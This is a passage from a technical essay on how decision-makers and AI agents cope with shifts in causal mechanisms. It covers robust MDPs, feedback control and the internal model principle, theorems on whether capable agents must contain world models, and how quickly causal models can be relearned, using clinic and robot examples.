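The same question arises when decisions follow one another. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition model. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the decision-maker knows only that the transition probabilities for each state $s$ and action $a$ lie in some set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. If these sets are independent of one another, we can find the maximin policy by working backwards from the end:

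$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s')\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $V_t(s)$ is the best guaranteed total reward from time $t$ on, and $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. The independence assumption, known as *rectangularity*, keeps the calculation simple but can make the policy too cautious.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross two corridors to earn a reward of 1. One of the corridors is icy, but nobody knows which. The robot falls with probability 0.5 on ice and never falls elsewhere, so it succeeds half the time. A rectangular model also allows for ice in both corridors, which lowers the guaranteed success rate to 0.25. If the robot could earn 0.4 by staying where it is, it would stay under the rectangular model, even though crossing earns 0.5 on average whichever corridor is icy. To avoid this, the model has to represent that the conditions in both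 corridors depend on the same unknown, namely which one is icy.

### Using causal knowledge to narrow the worst case

The method in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* is for decision-makers who know the causal graph but not the exact mechanisms. In the paper's motivating example, a hospital analyst knows that high LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart attacks and similar events, but not by how much. She wants a prescribing policy that works even if the effect is at the unfavourable end of the plausible range.

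The method first tests which mechanisms vary between subsets of the data, such as different cities or periods. It then models each uncertain variable with a structural equation, a weighted sum of the variable's direct causes plus a constant and noise. Fitting these equations separately to each subset gives a range for every weight. An optimiser finds the values within these ranges that minimise the expected reward, and the method chooses the best policy for those values.

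Avery, Pendse and Jensen, who developed the method, compared it with two versions of distributionally robust optimisation. They used synthetic data to estimate how badly a given policy could do, and compared the estimates with the worst result in 1,000 simulated datasets. The structural equations gave the most accurate estimates, and their advantage grew as the mechanisms became more uncertain. In policy learning, one of the alternatives failed to converge, and the other converged but its results varied more. Neither alternative converged after the researchers added a small amount of noise to the data.

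They also used data from an experiment in Michigan that tried different ways of encouraging people to vote in the 2006 primary. They built the model from five cities and tested it on five others, where the method had data on voters' characteristics but not on whether they voted. The structural equations again gave the most accurate estimates of the worst case, but the resulting policies were no better than those of the alternatives, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. The researchers attribute this to errors in the model. A more accurate estimate of the worst case need not lead to a better policy, because the estimate depends on every uncertain mechanism that affects the reward, while the choice of policy depends only on those that affect which action is best.

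The method depends heavily on its causal assumptions. It requires knowing the direct causes of every uncertain variable, and deliberately adding wrong arrows to the graph made the accuracy of the estimates more variable. The learned policies also performed worse as the true relations became less linear.

Two further assumptions limit where the method applies. The first is that the worst mechanisms of all the variables can occur together, so the method can be too cautious for the same reason as the robot's rectangular model. The second is that the same case is worst for every policy, because the method finds the worst case before choosing the policy. This is true in the clinic, where a lower prevalence never helps any of the four policies, but not in the example with $\gamma$, where $\gamma = -1$ is worst for a policy that follows the sign of $X^1$ and $\gamma = 1$ is worst for a policy that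 does the opposite.

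## The case that less than a causal model is enough

A decision-maker who commits to one policy in advance has to guard against every possible shift, but one who sees the result of each action can wait until a shift causes errors and then correct them. This approach requires much less knowledge than a causal model, though it has drawbacks.

### Correcting errors without explaining them

Suppose a controller heats a room. The temperature $y$ depends on the heater setting $u$ and on everything else, such as the weather, open windows and the number of people in the room. If $d$ is the combined effect of everything else, then

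$$y = bu + d$$

where $b$ is the number of degrees that each unit of the heater setting adds. The target temperature is $r$, so the error is $r - y$. After each reading, an *integral controller* changes the setting in proportion to the error:

$$u \leftarrow u + k(r - y)$$

The setting is therefore a running total of past errors, which explains the name. If $d$ stays constant, the next error is

$$r - b\,[u + k(r-y)] - d = (1 - kb)(r - y)$$

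Each correction multiplies the error by $1 - kb$. With $k = 0.5$, the error shrinks to zero for any $b$ between 0 and 4. Suppose the room starts at its target of 20 degrees, with $b = 1$, $u = 10$ and $d = 10$.

| Shift | First error | Multiplier | Error after ten corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold spell: $d$ falls to 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Heater loses half its power: $b = 0.5$ | 5 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
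| Heater becomes three times as strong: $b = 3$ | −20 | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| Someone installs a cooler instead: $b = -1$ | 20 | 1.5 | Over 1,000 |

The controller reacts the same way to a cold spell and an open window, and has no model of either. If it instead calculated the setting from a fixed model with $d = 10$, the room would stay 6 degrees too cold until the cold spell ended. But feedback fails when $b$ changes sign, because every correction then makes the error worse.

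The designer therefore has to know the sign of $b$ and an upper limit on its size. This is causal knowledge, since $b$ is the effect of an intervention on the heater. A defender of causal models could call it a small piece of a causal model, but it is only rough knowledge of a single effect, which is far less than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires.

Feedback also takes time, and errors made in the meantime can cause significant losses. In the example of the two towns with identical records, suppose something in the water has given everyone the symptom. If a clinic soon learns which of its treated patients were ill, it can treat 50 patients as a trial. About 15 will be ill in Town A and about 32 in Town B, so the clinic will misjudge which town it is in only about 1% of the time. It can then decide whether to keep treating without asking whether the symptom causes the disease. In Town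 A, the trial loses 0.40 per patient, or 20 in total, which a clinic that knew the causal direction would have avoided.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The title seems to imply that the heating controller must contain a model of the room and the weather, but the paper's theorem is much weaker.

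In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimises the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose a regulator uses two different actions in the same state. If they lead to different outcomes, always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common would make outcomes more predictable. If they lead to the same outcome, varying the action adds needless complexity.

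Conant and Ashby interpret the resulting rule from states to actions as a model of the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the rule may prescribe the same action in every state, which is hardly evidence of a model. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, because a clinic that made every patient ill would have a completely predictable outcome and so count as a perfect regulator. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

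Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator but uses a different notion of a model. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that affect each other step by step. The agent is a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the pair always stays within a set of acceptable states. An observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new information.

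To find these beliefs, the observer lists the environment states that can occur with each internal state of the agent. For example, once the temperature has settled at 20 degrees with $b = 1$, a heater setting of 16 can occur only when $d = 4$. The observer can therefore interpret this setting as a belief that everything else contributes 4 degrees.

Such beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator because it keeps a door open, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief", unlike a detective's, never changes in response to evidence. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that the only sensible way to design a regulator is to build a model first.

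### A model of the disturbance, not of its causes

A more demanding result from control theory, the *internal model principle*, requires a model, but only of how a disturbance behaves over time.

Suppose the weather cools the room by one more degree at every step. With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the integral controller ends up two degrees below its target and stays there, because half of a two-degree error is just enough to offset the next degree of cooling. A second running total, $v$, removes this lag:

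$$u \leftarrow u + k(r - y) + v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + m(r - y)$$

When the room is at its target, $v$ stays constant, so the heater setting rises steadily and cancels the steady cooling. With $k = 0.5$ and $m = 0.1$, this works for any $b$ between 0 and about 4.4. The improved controller can produce a steadily rising signal by itself, whereas the original could produce only a constant one.

Francis and Wonham proved the general principle for linear systems in the 1970s. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, describes it roughly as follows: a system that cancels every disturbance in some class must contain a subsystem that can generate all of those disturbances. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) shows that a controller also needs an internal model to follow a changing target, even without disturbances.

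This requirement applies to *robust* regulation, which must keep working when the system changes slightly. A controller that measured $d$ and knew $b$ exactly could calculate the right setting without an internal model, but any mistake about $b$ would leave a lasting error.

In return, the internal model protects against many mechanism shifts. In an example with constant signals, *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) shows that regulation still works after small changes to the system and arbitrary changes in how the disturbance enters it. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) considers disturbances that are polynomials in time, such as steady or accelerating drifts. With the right internal model, the error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the polynomial's coefficients.

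The internal model contains no information about what causes the signal. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Wonham called the environment a "convenient fiction" that stands in for the disturbances a controller must offset. But the designer must still know what kind of signal to expect, and a wrong assumption can make feedback harmful. Suppose the weather alternates between one degree warmer and one degree colder than average at each step. The original integral controller always reacts to the previous step, so the temperature swings 1.33 degrees either side of the target, compared with one degree under a constant setting.

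### Many goals in one environment

The heating controller has only one goal. An agent with many different goals may need to know more, though this is controversial. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs a predictive model if it can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

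Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, which make up the transition model. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of things that must happen now, next or eventually, and the *depth* of a goal is the length of the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

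The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Here $\delta$ is a failure rate, which measures regret in relative terms. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ such that

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent masters deeper goals. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate transition model if it maintains that rate on sufficiently deep goals.

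An outsider can find the probabilities by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to move forward on an icy floor succeed 70% of the time. Its goal is to make ten attempts from the same spot and succeed either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. It must commit to one alternative with its first action.

| $r$ | At most $r$ successes | More than $r$ successes |
|---|---|---|
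| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches 7, which suggests a success rate of about 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of up to 40% could switch only at 7 or 8. With 100 attempts instead of ten, the switching point would give the success rate to within about 0.02. The rest of the environment doesn't affect the bet because the robot can always return to the same spot and has unlimited time.

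Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

When a goal concerns only the next state, an agent only has to rank its actions by how likely they are to achieve it. It doesn't need to know whether the best one works 5% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that optimal choices for such goals give no useful bounds on any transition probability.

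### Low regret on average

An agent that is good at most tasks may still do very badly at a few, so a theorem that assumes low regret on every goal has limited use. Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* requires only low average regret over a suitable set of bets, and it allows the agent to randomise.

Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. An agent that chooses the worse side with probability $w$ has a relative regret of

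$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}$$

If the chances are 80% and 20%, then $m = 0.3$ and the regret is $0.75w$. So an average regret of 0.03 on such bets means the agent chooses the wrong side 4% of the time. Mistakes on nearly even bets add little regret, so low regret doesn't rule them out. But bets are nearly even only when the threshold is close to the true number of successes, so these mistakes have a limited effect on the estimate.

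Nayebi turns this into a bound on the average error of the estimated transition probabilities. If $\bar\delta$ is the average regret and we count bets with $m \geq 0.3$ as clear, the bound is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n} + \frac{4}{3}\bar\delta + O\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts in each bet and the last term becomes negligible as $n$ grows. With 400 attempts and an average regret of 0.03, the first two terms add up to 0.14. Other cut-offs for clear bets give different constants.

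With only one attempt, an agent should bet on success whether the chance of success is 51% or 99%, so we can learn almost nothing about that chance from its bets. Nayebi connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, noting that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but not for goals that require several coordinated steps.

### What a transition model leaves out

If choosing an action is an intervention, a transition model gives the effects of the agent's own actions. Nayebi notes that this puts the model on the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, the same level that Richens and Everitt's theorem reaches. But Richens and Everitt's causal model also gives the effects of outside changes that none of the agent's actions could bring about.

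The two towns illustrate the difference. Suppose a clinic decides each morning whether to open, and the state records the symptom and disease of that day's patient, if there is one. The transition model gives the probability of each combination of symptom and disease when the clinic opens. These probabilities are the same in both towns, so for any given goal, the same policy can be optimal in both. Yet giving everyone the symptom would have a different effect in each town, so the transition model can't predict that effect.

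It doesn't settle counterfactual questions either. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. They might cure the same patients, or each might cure exactly those the other fails to cure. The transition probabilities are the same either way. But if a patient has recovered on one drug, the other would certainly have worked if both drugs cure the same patients, and certainly have failed if they cure opposite halves. Nayebi shows that even perfect knowledge of the transition model generally leaves such questions open. An exception is a deterministic environment, where the transition model specifies exactly what each action would have led to.

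### Randomising agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning its environment by choosing at random if its failure rate is below one half. Above that limit, the agent's bets can be uninformative. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, but its choices contain no information about the environment.

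Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals can be enough when the agent doesn't randomise. Each goal offers two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose an action succeeds with an unknown probability $p$, and an optimal agent prefers trying for three failures in a row to trying for one success. Then $(1-p)^3$ must be at least $p$, so $p$ is at most 0.318. If the agent also prefers trying for one success to trying for four failures in a row, $p$ must be at least 0.276, so the two choices narrow $p$ to a range about 0.04 wide.

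Another theorem extends the recovery of transition probabilities to agents that can't see the full state. It seems to imply that an agent can know how the hidden states behave even if they all look the same. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains how it depends on the setup. The goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. After placing its bet, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, because there is no penalty for taking a long time. With a time penalty, the theorem might fail. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

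Nayebi takes this last route and defines bets in terms of future observations. An agent with low average regret must then choose correctly on most of the clear bets, but those choices don't reveal the exact odds. To find the odds, an outsider can ask the agent to choose between a bet and lotteries with known chances of winning. If the agent starts to prefer the lottery when its chance reaches 70%, the bet's chance must be about 70% too. This recovers the agent's predictions of future observations, but not the hidden mechanisms that produce those observations.

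### Knowing only part of the environment

No real agent is equally good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, a policy that isn't optimal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to complete each step has only 37% of the best agent's chance of completing 100 steps. The proof covers policies that depend only on the goal and the current state, so it doesn't rule out an agent with memory doing better.

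Lu and colleagues therefore assess each transition separately. If an agent does well on bets about one transition, its choices give an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, however it does on the others. For a probability of 0.7, a failure rate of 5% and a depth of 100, the bound on the error is below 0.02, compared with about 0.07 under the earlier theorem. However, checking whether a transition qualifies requires its true probability or a good estimate of it. The method can therefore check an agent in a simulator, but it can't by itself reveal how an unfamiliar environment works.

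In one experiment, an agent had to navigate a maze with 625 positions, planning with an incomplete model built from limited experience. It reliably collected a key and opened a door when the researchers placed them at transitions that passed the test, but often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed. Because the agent had an explicit model from the start, the experiment shows that the test can find the reliable parts of a model, but not that competent agents must develop one.

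These results suggest that an agent can succeed with an accurate model of only the transitions its plans rely on. But a shift can change which transitions those are. If someone blocks the agent's usual corridor, it may have to take a route it knows little about.

An agent with a single goal may need to know even less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an optimal policy reveals. They assume that the reward depends on the state, that the agent sees the state, and that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that use neither chance nor memory. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so each policy is optimal in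 an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to a fraction $1/m^n$ of the original range, which amounts to

$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

With 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 transition probabilities that can vary freely, so the policy provides about one bit for every 41 of them. So an agent can be optimal for one reward while its policy contains very little information about its environment. The calculation covers only exactly optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal ones to future work.

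By the same symmetry, if a new set of transition probabilities drawn at random replaced the old one, the old policy would have only a one in 95 trillion chance of remaining optimal. Mechanism shifts are usually much less drastic than that.

### New goals are not new mechanisms

All these theorems about agents concern what an agent must know to pursue one or more goals when the transition probabilities stay fixed. By themselves, they don't show that a transition model is necessary or sufficient for coping with a mechanism shift. How useful the old model remains depends on what has changed.

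A single disturbance need not cause difficulty. If someone carries the robot to another room, the robot sees its new position and the old probabilities still apply. The same is true of any other one-time change to the state that leaves the mechanisms alone, as long as the robot can see the result before it acts.

A lasting change does make the model wrong. If the floor becomes icier and forward moves succeed only 30% of the time, the robot's old plans may no longer be the best. A robot that learns the new probability, from someone else or through its own attempts, can make new plans without a causal graph. If the ice comes and goes, the robot's designers can add the condition of the floor to the state. The robot can then learn how it moves in each condition, but it won't be prepared for a condition it has never met.

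The transition model is not enough when a decision-maker learns which mechanism has changed but not how this affects the other variables. Suppose the clinic hears that everyone will have the symptom from tomorrow, and must decide today how much medicine to order. It needs to know whether 30% or 63% of patients will be ill, which it can't work out from the transition model.

Richens and Everitt, who proved the earlier theorem, and their colleagues use the same kind of case to defend the claim that robust agents need causal models. In their view, the results on goals and shifts are compatible and together show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$ within a state, but it needs that information to know the best response to every intervention on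 $X$ and $Y$.

This reply is sound for agents that must respond correctly to all such interventions without first observing their effects. How much extra knowledge they need depends partly on how often the state is recorded. If the symptom appears on Monday and causes the disease on Tuesday, weekly records combine the two in one state, while daily records put them in successive states. A transition model based on daily records can therefore capture the effect if the state includes any common causes. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that transition models contain some causal information and leave open exactly how much an agent needs to pursue many goals.

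The reply also allows for learning after a shift. Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that an agent that can't learn a good model in advance will have to learn some things as it acts, at a pace limited by how quickly it can interact with its environment. The clinic's trial of 50 patients is practical if the results arrive within a day. If the disease took ten years to become apparent, the clinic would have to treat patients for a decade before it could learn from its mistakes.

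## Whether the decision-maker can tell what has changed

A clinic that learns from trial patients has to know when to run a trial. Richens and Everitt's theorem avoids this difficulty because a policy oracle receives the intervention as an input. The obvious objection is that no real agent works this way, since real agents learn about the world through senses that are part of it. The oracle detects interventions from outside the causal graph, so it can adapt its policy to a shift even when it observes nothing.

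### Coping without notice

Richens and Everitt reply that an agent needs at least as much knowledge to cope with unknown shifts as with known ones. They add that the theorem also covers an agent that guesses the shift and acts on its guess, provided the resulting policies have low regret.

The logic is sound, but it applies only to agents that keep their regret low after every shift without being told about it. For a single decision, no such agent can exist. Suppose everyone who comes to the clinic in Town A has the symptom, and either all or none of them are ill. Both cases are interventions that the theorem requires an agent to handle. A clinic that treats each patient with probability $t$ has a regret of $1-t$ in the first case and $t$ in the second, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of them. Even a perfect causal model doesn't help, because the clinic sees the same symptom in every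 patient in both cases.

Every task the theorem covers has a similar limit. Some of the required shifts withhold the agent's observations, and domain dependence means that no action is best in every state. An agent that sees nothing and has no notice of the shift must act the same way in every state, so it has some regret in at least one. In Town A, the limit of 0.5 is too high for the outsider's method of reconstructing the causal model to work reliably. Richens and Everitt's reply therefore doesn't extend their conclusion to agents that decide once and without notice, though it applies better to agents that can gather evidence first.

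How much evidence an agent needs depends on which shifts it has to tell apart. Suppose the share of patients with the symptom in Town A rises from 38% to 74%. An epidemic may have raised the prevalence of the disease from 30% to 90%, or pollen may be giving the symptom to 71% of well patients instead of 20%.

| Policy | Earns in an epidemic | Earns with pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 0.80 | −0.40 |
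| Treat if the symptom is present | 0.70 | −0.26 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |

The clinic should treat everybody in an epidemic and nobody if the cause is pollen, but it cannot tell which is the case by counting symptoms. Without more evidence, the lowest regret it can guarantee is about 0.22, by treating five in six of the patients with the symptom, chosen at random. A causal model can also show the clinic which evidence to look for. Among patients with the symptom, 97% are ill in an epidemic and 32% if the cause is pollen, so diagnostic tests on a few of them would probably reveal the cause.

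A decision-maker only needs to distinguish between shifts that call for different actions. In the earlier example, the best bet on the biased coin is the same whichever intervention biased it, so the decision-maker doesn't need to know which one occurred.

### What an agent has to remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea as a theorem about memory. Their agent faces one of several environments, or *domains*, without being told which. The domain stays the same throughout an episode, and the agent sees the rest of the current state. Its memory can be any function of what has happened so far, and its actions depend only on its memory and its current goal.

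Two domains are *control-equivalent* if the same actions are near-optimal in both, for every goal and every state, so an agent can treat them as one. Domains that are not control-equivalent may still share an action that is good enough in both. The theorem therefore concerns domains with a shared *bottleneck*, a state that every near-optimal policy reaches with probability at least $\rho$ in each domain. At the bottleneck, no action is good in both domains, and for some goal a good action is worth at least $g$ more than any other.

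Suppose the agent's expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every domain, for every goal. Rewards that arrive $t$ steps later count $\gamma^t$ times as much as immediate ones. If the agent reaches the bottleneck at time $t$, each wrong action there costs at least $\gamma^t g$ in these terms. The probability of a wrong action is therefore at most

$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^t g}$$

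In the first domain the agent takes one of that domain's good actions with probability at least $1 - \eta_1$. In the second domain those actions are wrong, so it takes them with probability at most $\eta_2$. Since its actions depend only on its memory and goal, the difference must come from its memory. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the distributions of its memory at the bottleneck in the two domains, then

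$$\mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_2) \geq 1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$$

For example, if both error probabilities are at most 0.1, the total variation distance is at least 0.8. If the two domains were equally likely, someone who knew both distributions and could read the agent's memory could then guess the domain correctly at least 90% of the time.

This requirement is much weaker than having a causal model. With two domains, one stored bit can be enough. A second theorem gives a condition under which the memory contains more. It uses *probe goals*, which concern only the next state, such as being one square higher after the next move. If we can estimate from the agent's memory how well every action would serve every probe goal, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$, we can also recover the probabilities of the next state. The error in those probabilities is at most $2(\varepsilon_{\text{val}} +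 \varepsilon_{\text{span}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$ allows for a limited choice of probe goals. The assumption is close to the conclusion, because the value of a probe goal is a prediction about the next state. We recover part of a transition model for the current domain, but not a causal graph.

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in a small simulated maze. The agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where one arm leads up and the other down, and must reach the end of a particular arm. The controls work normally in one domain, but "up" and "down" are swapped in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 for every move. The researchers trained each type of agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated the training eight times.

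After training, they checked whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from an agent's internal state when it returned to the fork. They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position from its internal state and chosen action, and compared the decoder with a baseline that always guessed the most common next position.

| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified on return to the fork | Decoder error (error when guessing) |
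|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 50% | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Remembers a window of three steps | 0.88 | 97% | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Learned memory of positions | 0.75 | 97% | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Learned memory of positions and actions | 0.78 | 100% | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, but knows the domain | 1.00 | – | 0.00 (0.50) |
| Learned memory, and knows the domain | 0.78 | – | 0.00 (0.52) |

Choosing an arm at random and sticking with it would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse because its training rewarded opposite actions at the same fork, so it often failed to commit to an arm before time ran out. The agents with a learned memory fell well short of perfect success, as did the agent that was given the domain, which suggests that training was part of the problem. Among the agents that had memory but were not given the domain, the one that succeeded most often had the least informative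 internal state, as measured by the decoder. The differences in success are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they give no sign that agents with more informative internal states perform better.

On an agent's first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. The corridor contains no evidence about the vertical controls, so no agent could know the domain at that point. Yamin and colleagues define near-optimality by comparison with the best policy for someone who knows the domain. By their first theorem, an agent without that knowledge cannot be near-optimal in this maze at the precision the theorem requires. The successful agents tried a direction and turned back if it was wrong. Turning back adds two moves and lowers total value by less than 0.04, including the effect of the delay. If one wrong step ended the episode, agents that didn't know the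 domain would lose half of all possible successes.

How much an agent loses from an informative mistake therefore matters as much as whether it is told about the shift. The experiment tests only whether agents can recognise a domain they encountered in training, so it provides no evidence about unfamiliar shifts.

### Planning with a belief about the shift

An agent's memory can also contain probabilities. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the clinic assigns to an epidemic, with pollen as the only alternative. The expected utility is then $1.2\beta - 0.40$ for treating everybody and $0.96\beta - 0.26$ for treating only patients with the symptom. The clinic should treat nobody if $\beta$ is below 0.27, everybody if it is above 0.58, and only patients with the symptom if it is in between. This last policy is the clinic's old rule, which would not be the best policy if the clinic knew which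 explanation was true.

Suppose the clinic starts at $\beta = 0.5$, where the best policy earns 0.22 per patient, and tests one patient who has the symptom. If the patient is ill, $\beta$ rises to 0.75 and the clinic should treat everybody. If the patient is well, $\beta$ falls to 0.04 and it should treat nobody. The test raises expected earnings from later patients to 0.32 each, and certainty about the cause would raise them to 0.40. The clinic can therefore calculate before testing whether a test is worth its price.

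Ceriscioli and Mohan extend this approach to sequences of actions. They use a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. In their causal version, a state consists of several variables, each with its own mechanism, and a shift is an intervention $\sigma$ on those mechanisms. Their example is a delivery rover that moves from a city with mild weather to a place where friction, visibility and wear on its parts may differ.

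The rover needs a joint belief $b(s, \sigma)$ about the state and the shift, because the same observation can be evidence about both. If it moves less far than expected, it may be on a slippery patch, or all the ground in the new place may be slippery. After taking action $a$ and observing $o'$, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s', \sigma) \propto O(s', o') \sum_s \Big[\prod_i T_i(v_i' \mid a, \mathrm{pa}_i; \sigma)\Big]\, b(s, \sigma)$$

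Here $s'$ is the new state, made up of the values $v_i'$, and $T_i$ is the mechanism of variable $i$ after the shift. The factor $O(s', o')$ is 1 if the state fits the observation and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\propto$ means the right-hand side must still be divided by the probability of the observation so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The *value function* gives the highest expected reward that the agent can obtain starting from each belief. Ceriscioli and Mohan's main theorem is that this function is *piecewise linear and convex* for any fixed number of steps, even when the shift is unknown. In the clinic, its graph against $\beta$ consists of three straight segments, each steeper than the last.

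The proof works backwards from the last step. With one action left, the expected reward of each action is a weighted average over states and shifts, so it is linear in the belief. The value function is the maximum of these linear functions. With more steps left, the agent chooses an action and a plan for what to do after each possible observation. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, which makes the belief update nonlinear, but averaging over observations multiplies by the same probability and cancels the division. The value of every complete plan is therefore linear in the belief, and there are finitely many plans.

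Standard planning algorithms depend on this form, and Ceriscioli and Mohan note that other kinds of uncertainty about the environment can destroy it. Convexity also means that free information never lowers an agent's expected reward.

But the right form doesn't make plans easy to compute. With two actions and two possible observations, the construction in the proof allows for 2 plans with one decision left, 8 with two, 128 with three and 32,768 with four, before the planner discards inferior ones. Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments, so we don't know how large a problem their method can handle. The planner also needs a set of possible shifts that includes the real one. Since the update treats the shift as permanent, a second shift partway through would make the update unreliable.

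A planner could do much the same calculation without a causal graph, using a list of complete transition models, one for each domain. The graph adds a compact way to generate this list. If ten mechanisms each have a normal and an altered version, those 20 versions describe 1,024 environments, including combinations the planner has never encountered. This advantage depends on modularity, meaning that each altered version works the same way in every combination.

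An agent might also learn the possibilities for itself. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a model with several causal graphs, each applying under a different hidden condition. Their curiosity-driven agent intervenes to discover the graphs and the conditions that trigger them. They argue that a mechanism that seems to drift is often a fixed one that the agent observes only in part, as with the drug-resistant disease when the model leaves out the strain.

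### How quickly a model can be relearned

A decision-maker who can't list the possible shifts in advance may have to relearn part of their model from new data. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) conjectured that relearning is faster when the model has the correct causal structure. If only one mechanism has changed, the learner can then update that mechanism and keep the rest unchanged.

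Their argument is based on how many parameters a model must relearn. Suppose a cause and an effect each have $N$ possible values, and the distribution of the cause changes. A model that factors the joint distribution in the causal direction has to relearn $N - 1$ parameters, while one that factors it in the anticausal direction has to relearn all $N^2 - 1$. For $N = 10$, that is 9 parameters against 99. In 10,000 simulated runs with $N = 10$, the causal model adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models did equally well. Bengio and colleagues proposed using this difference in speed to discover causal directions, but acknowledged that the advantage would be smaller if the mechanism of the effect changed instead.

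Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that the number of parameters does not fully explain how fast a model adapts. They studied stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model slightly after each new example to improve its fit. The standard guarantees for this method depend mainly on how far the parameters have to move, measured as the squared distance between their old and new values on a logarithmic scale, and not on how many there are.

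For the clinic, we can measure this distance in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The causal model contains the prevalence and the rates at which ill and well patients show the symptom. The anticausal model contains the share of patients with the symptom, and the rates of illness with and without it. The table shows the sum of the squared changes in log-odds after three shifts in Town A.

| Shift | Causal model | Anticausal model |
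|---|---|---|
| Prevalence rises from 30% to 50% | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| Symptom appears in 60% of patients, ill or well | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Symptom appears in 10% of patients, ill or well | 13.50 | 6.76 |

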